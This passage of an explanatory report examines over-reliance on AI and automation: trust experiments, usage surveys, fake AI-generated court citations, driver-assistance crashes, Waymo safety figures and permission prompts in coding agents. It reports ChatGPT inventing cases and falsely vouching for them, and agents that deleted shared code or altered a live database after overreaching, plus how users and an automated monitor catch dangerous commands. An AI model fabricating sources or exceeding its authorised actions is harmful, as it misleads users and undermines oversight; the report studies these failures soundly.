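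The fire-alarm study complicates this, because people had watched the robot fail and followed it anyway. Georgia Tech notes that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Robinette and colleagues suggest that the smoke and time pressure led people to see the robot as an authority figure. People may instead have thought that a robot could get lost on the way to a meeting and still know where the exits were, which would explain why mistakes during the evacuation had more effect.

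Aversion therefore seems most likely when a mistake is obvious and affects the decision at hand, and the person has time to choose something else. In everyday use, a chatbot's mistakes are often not obvious. A wrong answer about a medicine looks just like a right one, and the user may never connect it with what happens later. Aversion can also lead to under-reliance, because an algorithm that errs may still be more accurate than the person who abandons it.

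### Do people who fear AI rely on it less?

The experiments suggest that people who trust AI less follow fewer of its wrong answers, which fits the natural expectation that people who fear AI would check it more carefully. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with more trust in AI were considerably more likely to accept faulty advice. But they rated their trust after solving the puzzles, so relying on the assistant may have affected their ratings. In a 2025 study of dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trust explained only about 6% of the variation in how much they relied on AI advice, but about 21% of the variation in how well they stuck to their own judgement when the advice was wrong.

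Distrusting AI's answers is different from fearing AI. Someone who fears a takeover because they think AI is extremely capable may, for the same reason, accept what it says about a tax form. Another person may think chatbots are too stupid to threaten anyone, and so check every line they write.

Research on "AI anxiety" bears more directly on whether anxiety makes people careful. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, reports that people anxious about using technology trust it less and find it less acceptable. *Insights into the relationship between anxiety and attitudes toward artificial intelligence* found that more anxious nursing students used AI less, but the correlation was only −0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. *Predictors of High School Students' Intentions and Behaviors*, a survey, found that anxious students were as willing as others to use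 AI for learning but applied its output less. They also evaluated its answers slightly less, which would be surprising if anxiety made people careful.

These studies mostly measure fears other than the one in the *Terminator* films. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* describes a standard 21-item questionnaire that covers anxiety about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, becoming dependent on it and finding humanoid machines scary. A student could score high because they find the software confusing. Using AI less also doesn't mean catching its mistakes, since a person who consults a chatbot once a month may still believe everything it says.

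There seems to be no good study of whether people who fear an AI takeover accept fewer wrong answers from AI. Researchers could run one by combining Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe with Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

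## Unchecked answers: workplace surveys and invented court citations

Many people who worry about AI use it every day. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 American adults taken between 5 July and 1 August 2026. In that survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults.

Other surveys found the same mixture. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports on an Elon University poll of 1,505 adults. Among those who used language models, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on them instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts. *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (Navigator Research, 2026) summarises an earlier survey in which 70% of respondents were concerned about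 the growing use of AI and 77% used it, so at least 47% must have been both concerned about AI and using it.

| Survey of US adults | Date | Use | Worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | December 2025 | 77% use AI, 49% at least weekly | 70% are concerned about growing use of AI |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 49% use chatbots, 24% daily | 40% expect AI to affect society badly, 31% expect it to affect them badly |
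| Rainie and Anderson | May 2026 | 65% used a language model in the past week | 69% expect AI to weaken bonds between people |
| Rutgers | July 2026 | 72% have used a major AI tool, 27% use AI daily | 50% are worried about AI |

Elon's figure for use in a single week is higher than Pew's figure for people who ever use a chatbot, and three months of growth can't plausibly explain the difference. The two polls used different samples and wording. Some people may also not think of everything they use as a chatbot, including the AI summaries at the top of search results, which 60% told Pew they read.

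Outside the United States, frequent use of AI is more often associated with positive feelings about it. Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries for Microsoft between April and July 2026 and found that optimism about AI outweighed concern overall (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In general, people who used AI more trusted it more and worried less. Negative emotions about AI outweighed positive ones in only three countries: the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

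Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) cites Gallup's finding that 68% of daily AI users in the United States are worried. That is 20 points above the Rutgers figure from about the same time, so neither should be taken as exact. Diego-Rosell, a scientist at Gallup, told Gault that nobody knows whether using AI makes people comfortable with it or people who already trust it are more willing to use it. Gallup also measured only one kind of trust, whether people think AI gives accurate information.

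### Which tasks people would hand to AI

People are choosier about what they delegate to AI than usage figures suggest. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) describes a survey of 2,500 American adults on 16–19 March 2026. Respondents tended to be comfortable with AI proofreading for them or searching online, but less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. Answers differed only slightly by age.

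This is a sensible way to sort tasks, because a missed typo usually does less harm than a missed tumour. But searching online is riskier than it sounds, since people search for medical and legal answers too. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a senior English prosecutor had cited a nonexistent precedent in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to the passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Two judges called her explanation of how she came to rely on the case "unsatisfactory".

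People also use AI for the subjects that make them uncomfortable. One in five American adults told Pew Research Center that they get medical advice from chatbots. In the Elon poll, 49% of users said a language model had played a role in managing a medical condition, and 29% said the same of a major financial decision. An uninsured woman in a Navigator Research focus group sent ChatGPT pictures of her freckles and relied on it to tell her whether to see a doctor. Otherwise she would have called her mother, who would have told her to search Google.

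Most of these people would probably say they take advice from AI but make the decision themselves. Respondents to the Rutgers survey made a similar distinction. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure without human supervision, but 34% would let it assist with hiring. Keeping the final decision is a safeguard if the person can tell when the advice is wrong, but people often couldn't in the laboratory experiments with planted errors.

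### What workers say about checking

In a study published in 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG asked workers whether they checked AI output. The study covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work, 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The 66% presumably refers to employees who use AI, since only 58% of all employees do. That would be about 38% of all employees.

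University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) report that 57% of respondents in Australia had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 59% had made mistakes because of AI. Since the second figure is higher, at least a few respondents made mistakes with AI but didn't report ever skipping a check. They may have checked and missed the error, or used the tool badly in some other way.

The headline figures also don't show how often people skip a check. An employee who once sent a routine email without reading it closely counts the same as one who never checks anything. In the Elon poll, the same share of users, 66%, said they actively cross-checked AI's answers against other sources. The two results are compatible, because someone who checks the important answers and lets the rest go could truthfully report both. If the two surveys had questioned the same people, at least 32% of them would have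 reported both.

Self-reports also miss mistakes, because people can only report the ones they noticed. The least careful employee in an office may honestly report none. Other people overreport AI mistakes, since blaming AI is more comfortable than taking the blame. People also describe their own conduct generously, as they seem to have done when pollsters asked whether they were polite to chatbots, and employees have more reason to exaggerate how much they check their work.

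Averages across 47 countries need extra caution because a question about AI may be easy to understand in one country and confusing in another, as Lau and Nugroho point out in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. The Melbourne study is still good evidence that unchecked reliance is common, since two-thirds of AI users admitted to something their employers would dislike. But it can't provide a rate of over-reliance, because nobody counted the wrong outputs.

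### *Mata v. Avianca*

Courts provide better evidence that a particular answer was wrong, because a judge can check whether a cited case exists. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which Judge P. Kevin Castel decided in Manhattan in June 2023. His opinion describes how the fake cases reached him.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had brought it too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed precedents to oppose this, but his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT, which he took to be a powerful search engine, and it gave him several cases that supported his argument. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, and he didn't look up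 the cases either.

Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find several of the cited cases, and Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, which produced text that looked like extracts from judges' opinions, and LoDuca filed it. Schwartz had searched elsewhere for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it, but he assumed it was unpublished or hard to find.

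He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It answered that they were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel did not object to lawyers using AI, but he especially criticized these two for standing by the cases after others had questioned them.

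Schwartz could have sincerely told a pollster that he had verified the AI's output. But he had checked it by asking the same AI whether the case was real. Since the AI could have invented that assurance too, its second answer gave him little reason to believe the first. His failed search for the case was much better evidence of whether it existed, but he explained it away.

A lawyer for the insurer State Farm made a less obvious version of the same mistake. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports that nonexistent authorities appeared in eight of her firm's court filings. The lawyer said she had believed that her legal AI platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. She was wrong, but her belief was more reasonable than Schwartz's, since software could do that. People who buy a specialised legal tool may expect citation checking to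 be included.

Even lawyers who have been caught don't reliably check their citations. *ai hallucinations* (Masnick, June 2026) describes how lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, got into trouble over fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more of them. The programmer Simon Willison had hoped that publicity about Schwartz would warn off other lawyers, but two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive.

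### What the database counts

Willison had changed his mind after seeing a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It lists court decisions around the world that deal with material invented by AI. At the end of 2025 it listed about 712 decisions, about 90% of them issued that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 the total had reached 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

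Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. To enter the database, a case generally needs a court or tribunal to have found, or at least implied, that someone relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions at his discretion. Most entries concern fake citations, but others involve false quotations or real cases that don't support the argument. Hicks notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. One entry from Colombia involves a judge.

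The entries are less certain than a simple total suggests. Of 50 entries dated 4–18 November 2025, 39 list the AI tool as "implied", and only two name a tool. In one of those two, a Kentucky lawyer had researched the cases himself and then asked ChatGPT to highlight their favourable arguments, yet the database lists three fabricated cases. In a Missouri entry, the court later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person, not AI, had made the errors. Other counts follow different rules. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

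Penalties have grown since *Mata*. In a 2026 insurance dispute in Massachusetts, a federal judge found that a California lawyer had relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings in three filings. The judge barred him from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Fortune (2026) reports the largest such penalty in American history, a $110,000 sanction against two lawyers in Oregon for 23 fabricated citations and eight invented quotations.

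The number of cases gives no error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI. Even that number wouldn't be enough to show how careful the users are. A filing enters the database only after several things have happened, roughly as follows:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share in which AI invents something × share of those that users fail to correct × share of those that the database captures

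Only the left-hand side, the number of cases in the database, is known, and the same number could come from very careful users or very careless ones. Suppose people made a million AI-assisted filings and the AI invented something in 10% of them, or 100,000. The database would contain 2,000 cases if users missed the inventions in 2% of those filings and it captured every filing they missed. It would also contain 2,000 if users missed 80% and it captured one in 40.

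Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) counts about 955 documented incidents among roughly 40 million cases filed in American courts since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. Clio sells software to lawyers, so it has an interest in a low figure, but the bigger problem is that the 40 million include all the cases in which nobody used AI. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents*, published by Social Science Space (2026), similarly describes the recorded incidents as a tiny share of litigation. It says the total would probably remain relatively small even if undetected incidents were included, though it describes those as especially dangerous.

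Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. His quarterly count also fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He largely credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, the count fell mainly because AI tools invent fewer citations, and the drop doesn't show that people have become better at checking.

Part of the fall may also disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The four quarterly figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years, yet the database held only about 712 at the end of 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, he must have added about 230 of the older cases later. The most recent quarters are probably the least complete. Errors may also be getting harder to spot. Anyone can search for a case that doesn't exist, but somebody has to read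 a real case to discover that it doesn't support an argument.

### Why worried people keep using AI

Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the Rutgers report, told Rutgers that people adopt AI "because it is useful, convenient or expected of us". People can adopt AI for any of those reasons and still worry about it. Giving up AI also wouldn't prevent many of the things they worry about. In the Elon poll, 64% thought AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. An accountant who fears for her job won't save it by refusing to use AI, and might lose it sooner.

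Pressure at work probably explains a good deal of use. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work and 31% said their job required it. If everyone required to use AI does so, they make up about 70% of those who use it for work. "Required" could mean anything from a formal rule to a boss who keeps asking, but in either case use is a poor sign of enthusiasm. Employer pressure can't explain the rest, though. Half of the adults without jobs in the Elon poll used a language model every week, and 55% of ChatGPT users used it only for personal reasons. People who use AI to represent themselves in court aren't doing so because an employer makes them, either.

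There is some evidence that people think others are the ones at risk. In the Elon poll, 55% of adults weren't confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically. Yet 42% of users said AI had improved their own critical thinking, and only 8% said it had made it worse. The comparison is imperfect because the first question was about the future and the second was about the effects so far.

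Pew Research Center found a similar pattern, with 40% expecting AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 31% expecting it to be bad for them personally. Someone near retirement could reasonably answer those two questions differently, but the gap was slightly wider among adults under 30 (48% and 37%), who have most of their working lives ahead of them. Not everyone can hold this belief, because 39% of users in the Elon poll admitted to growing too dependent themselves.

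People seem to use AI mostly because they judge that it usually helps, and they are often right. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Most people in Gallup's survey didn't think AI was better than people at giving medical advice, but a person with no doctor to ask is comparing it with a web search. Similarly, Hicks points out that people who represent themselves in court often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer.

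A tool can be useful and still be unsafe to leave unchecked. Checking an answer is worthwhile when the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of the check. Skipping the check may be rational for a suggested film or a rough draft, but an error in a court citation can be expensive. Suppose a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour needs two minutes to look up a case, so each check costs $10. With a penalty of $10,000, like the maximum in Massachusetts, checking is worthwhile if more than one citation in 1,000 would lead to a sanction. Including the client's losses would lower that threshold.

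AI's error rate could be far above one in 1,000. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Tools have improved since, and not every hallucination is an invented case or ends in a sanction. Even so, convenience alone doesn't explain why a lawyer would risk a career to save two minutes. Schwartz and the State Farm lawyer both seem to have thought the risk was small, Schwartz because he didn't realise that ChatGPT could invent cases, and the State Farm lawyer because she thought her software had checked her citations.

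Frequent use of AI doesn't seem to correct such mistaken beliefs. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and all adults got 48%, about what they would be expected to get by guessing.

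## Partly automated cars: feared in surveys, over-trusted on the road

A mistaken belief about what a system can do is more dangerous in a car than in a law office, because a driver may have only seconds to correct it. The mistake is easy to make, since people use the word "self-driving" for two different products. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers within the lane and controls the speed, but a person has to watch the road constantly and take over when it fails. A driverless car does all the driving, so its passengers can sleep.

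Engineers rate automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and driver assistance of this kind is Level 2. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, explains the higher levels in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*. A Level 4 car needs no human input but works only in certain places or conditions. Waymo's taxis, which carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, are Level 4. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere.

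### Fear of driverless cars

The American Automobile Association (AAA) surveys Americans about self-driving cars every year. In January 2025, 61% were afraid to ride in one, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025), while 13% would trust one and the rest were unsure. Fear rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, as Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports, and was 66% in 2024. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives the 2025 margin of error as 4.4 points, so the drop from 2024 to 2025 could be chance, but the rise from 2022 to 2023 is too large for that.

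Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults a similar question in February 2026, and 71% said they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Only 5% had ridden in one. Among those who had, 40% would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. Riding in one may reassure people, but nervous people are also less likely to try it.

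People also fear driverless taxis in places where they already operate. Waymo runs in Los Angeles, yet MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 people in which most county residents doubted the safety of such services.

In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), malfunction was the most common concern at every level of automation. This fear has little to do with Skynet, and people who hold it are hardly overlooking everyday harm, since they are afraid of a crash. But between 2019 and 2025, drivers came to trust Level 2 assistance more and felt less comfortable with driverless taxis. Rising trust in assistance may be justified if the systems have improved, but it becomes over-trust when drivers stop supervising them.

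### Owners who stop watching the road

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports how 604 American owners who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems said they behaved at the wheel when IIHS researchers surveyed them in 2021. The table's figures for roads with traffic lights come from multiplying two of the paper's percentages.

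| | GM Super Cruise | Tesla Autopilot | Nissan ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners surveyed | 200 | 202 | 202 |
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Comfortable doing so on major roads with traffic lights | 7% | 21% | 4% |
| Text at least sometimes with the system on | 49% | 44% | 19% |
| Text at least sometimes with the system off | 14% | 18% | 10% |
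| Think texting is safe with the system on | 60% | 32% | 14% |
| Have had to take over suddenly | 25% | 48% | 23% |

None of these systems can safely replace the driver, even briefly. GM lets Super Cruise users take their hands off the wheel in some conditions, so doing that isn't necessarily over-reliance. They still have to watch the road, but 54% said they at least sometimes looked away for more than a few seconds while using the system, compared with 12% when driving unassisted.

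Some drivers may switch on assistance only on quiet motorways, where they might text more anyway, and this could explain some of the difference. Drivers may also underreport texting, or not remember which system was on. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), describes an earlier trial that observed volunteers in a Volvo for four weeks instead of relying on their memory. In the second part of the trial, they were more likely to take their eyes off the road or use their hands for something else with the lane-centring system on than when driving manually. This fits the laboratory finding that people watch a machine less closely when it usually works.

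The AAA and IIHS surveys sampled different groups, so together they don't show that Americans fear self-driving cars but let their own cars drive themselves. AAA asked a broad sample of Americans, while IIHS asked people who had bought a particular car and regularly used its assistance. IIHS turned away 256 people because they never or almost never used the system in their car, and the most distrustful owners were probably among them.

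A single AAA survey comes closer to showing the contradiction. In 2023, 68% of respondents were afraid of self-driving cars, and 22% expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision. But those figures add up to only 90%, so the two groups may not overlap at all. There is good evidence that many Americans fear driverless cars and that many owners over-trust driver assistance, but not that the same people do both.

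Each car reminds an inattentive driver to look at the road or hold the wheel, but these reminders did not reliably correct the owners' behaviour. Among Autopilot users who received a reminder while doing something else, 36% said they did that activity less often as a result, but 19% said they did it more often. Among Super Cruise users, 7% said they did it less often and 10% more often. A driver might reasonably treat the reminders as permission to look away until the next one, but doing so is dangerous. Some owners admitted fooling the sensors, for example by strapping a water bottle to the steering wheel.

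Most owners still liked the safeguards, and more than half of each group called the reminders "extremely helpful" for getting drivers to pay attention. The survey does not show how many crashes the inattention caused. According to Mueller and colleagues, the evidence is mixed on whether Level 2 systems improve safety.

### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV on the shoulder, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

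Autopilot did not yet respond to stop signs or traffic lights. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control while the system continued to steer. He testified that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake. That expectation was over-trust, but drivers also reach for dropped phones in cars with no automation, so he might have taken his eyes off the road even without Autopilot.

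Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company 33% responsible and McGee primarily responsible. The verdict made Tesla liable for $19.5 million in compensatory damages to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla argued that carmakers aren't responsible for reckless drivers and that the verdict "defies common sense", according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, concluding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

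Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and others have filed briefs supporting it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Applying that limit to the $42.6 million in compensatory damages would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million. *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that also supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending when last updated in July 2026.

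Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive damages have no legal basis, pointing out that the jury mostly blamed the driver. But a company responsible for a third of a crash can still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, depending largely on what it knew and what it could have done.

### What investigators told Tesla

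The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents in the United States, had criticised Autopilot well before the Key Largo crash. In 2016 a Model S on Autopilot drove under a truck that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. In its 2017 report, the NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to give way, the Tesla driver for relying too much on automation, and Tesla for a design that let him pay no attention for long periods. The car checked for force on the steering wheel, which the NTSB considered a poor way to keep drivers engaged because a person can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

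The board recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were meant for. In March 2019 another driver died in a similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, eight weeks before the one in Key Largo. The NTSB later named Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot as one of the causes. Tesla replied that these restrictions don't apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where the system is suitable to use.

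The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) finished a review of 956 Tesla crashes in April 2024. It found that Autopilot let drivers do too much with too little monitoring, and that its name suggested the driver was not in control. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings, though it did not accept the agency's analysis. When IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems, "Autopilot" stood out for suggesting that drivers could pay attention to other things.

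Tesla is also fighting a class action by customers who say it misled them about "self-driving" cars. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports Tesla's argument that nobody has proved every buyer saw the disputed statement on its website. That may be a good defence against a class action, but the name alone can mislead a driver who never read the website.

Not every crash with Autopilot on is a case of over-trust. In July 2026 the NTSB reported on a Tesla that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Better monitoring of the driver's eyes might not have prevented the crash.

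The IIHS survey offers some evidence that a carmaker's choices affect how far drivers trust a system. GM limited Super Cruise to mapped highways at the time, and few of its users were comfortable leaving the car unsupervised on roads with traffic lights. Autopilot worked on many more roads, and three times as many of its users were comfortable leaving the car unsupervised on roads with traffic lights. But Super Cruise also used a camera to track the driver's eyes, and its users were the most willing of any group surveyed to stop watching the road. GM's television advertisements, which showed drivers clapping along to a song, probably contributed to this.

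The owners also differed. Super Cruise users were older, for instance, and a quarter of Autopilot users were under 35. Mueller and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the system from the effect of its customers. Still, it seems fair to hold both the driver and Tesla responsible when McGee chose to look for his phone at 62 mph, on a road where Tesla had chosen to let Autopilot work after investigators warned about exactly this kind of misuse.

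### Are driverless taxis safer than human drivers?

People who fear driverless cars may be overestimating the danger. Waymo publishes a comparison of its taxis with human drivers that covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's crash rate is the number of its vehicles involved in crashes, regardless of fault, divided by the miles its taxis drove. The rate for human drivers is based on police reports and estimates of the miles driven in the same areas, with more weight given to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

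| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is based on about three serious crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

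Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes its crash and mileage data so others can check it, and its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. The most questionable step is a correction for crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, a national estimate that may be wrong for its cities. Without the correction, the human rate in the second row would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the other two rows, so unreported crashes there would make human drivers look safer than they are.

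The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human figures include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver. Waymo also says its cars haven't driven far enough to compare deaths alone, so nobody can tell from these figures whether they would kill people more or less often than human drivers do.

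Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the gap. However, the insurer Swiss Re produced that study with Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files the federal crash reports, but it compares only the types of crash, so it can't show whether driverless cars crash less.

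On city streets where Waymo operates, a person who refuses a ride because they expect a human to drive more safely is probably wrong. But most of AAA's respondents were answering about self-driving cars in general, which could include another company's car on an icy motorway, and Waymo's record is weak evidence about the safety of that ride. Some respondents may simply dislike being unable to take the wheel.

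Waymo's record is good evidence about its driverless cars, but not about driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot. A Tesla owner who hears that "self-driving cars" are safer than people could wrongly conclude that it is fine to look for a phone with Autopilot on.

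## Permission prompts in a coding agent: how often people catch a dangerous command

A driver using Autopilot has to notice danger unaided, but a coding agent can stop and ask before it does something risky. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug. The agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands on the user's computer, looks at the results and continues until the task seems finished. The user can check the edited code afterwards, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

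Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may go further than the user wanted to help, misjudge what a command will affect, follow an attacker's instructions hidden in something it reads, or pursue a goal of its own. Only the last resembles Skynet, and Anthropic said when it published the list that it wasn't seeing this in practice. Its internal log included an agent that deleted shared copies of code after misinterpreting an instruction, and another that tried to alter a live database. A permission prompt can guard against all four dangers if the user reads it.

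Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but a plan also gives users more to disagree with. They may prefer a different design, for example, while few would object to a command that lists the files in a folder.

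Many users avoid the prompts altogether. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. About half of command-line Claude Code users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered anything run through a common programming language such as Python, which leaves very little for a prompt to catch.

People who face too many requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and some users did this to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 reports. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever that file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human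 Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, is the least informative.

### The planted command

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, so Anthropic also tested how many dangerous commands people would catch. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing harmful could run.

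Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The later rate is not far above the 3% of ordinary prompts that Claude Code's users reject, so by then the testers may barely have been distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's proposed actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside what the user authorised. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two checks caught the command, and the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

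| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which is where a second check would have been most useful.

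Fatigue can't explain most of the testers' failures, because about five in six approved the command even early on. It may not explain the whole decline either, since Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

### How the study could mislead

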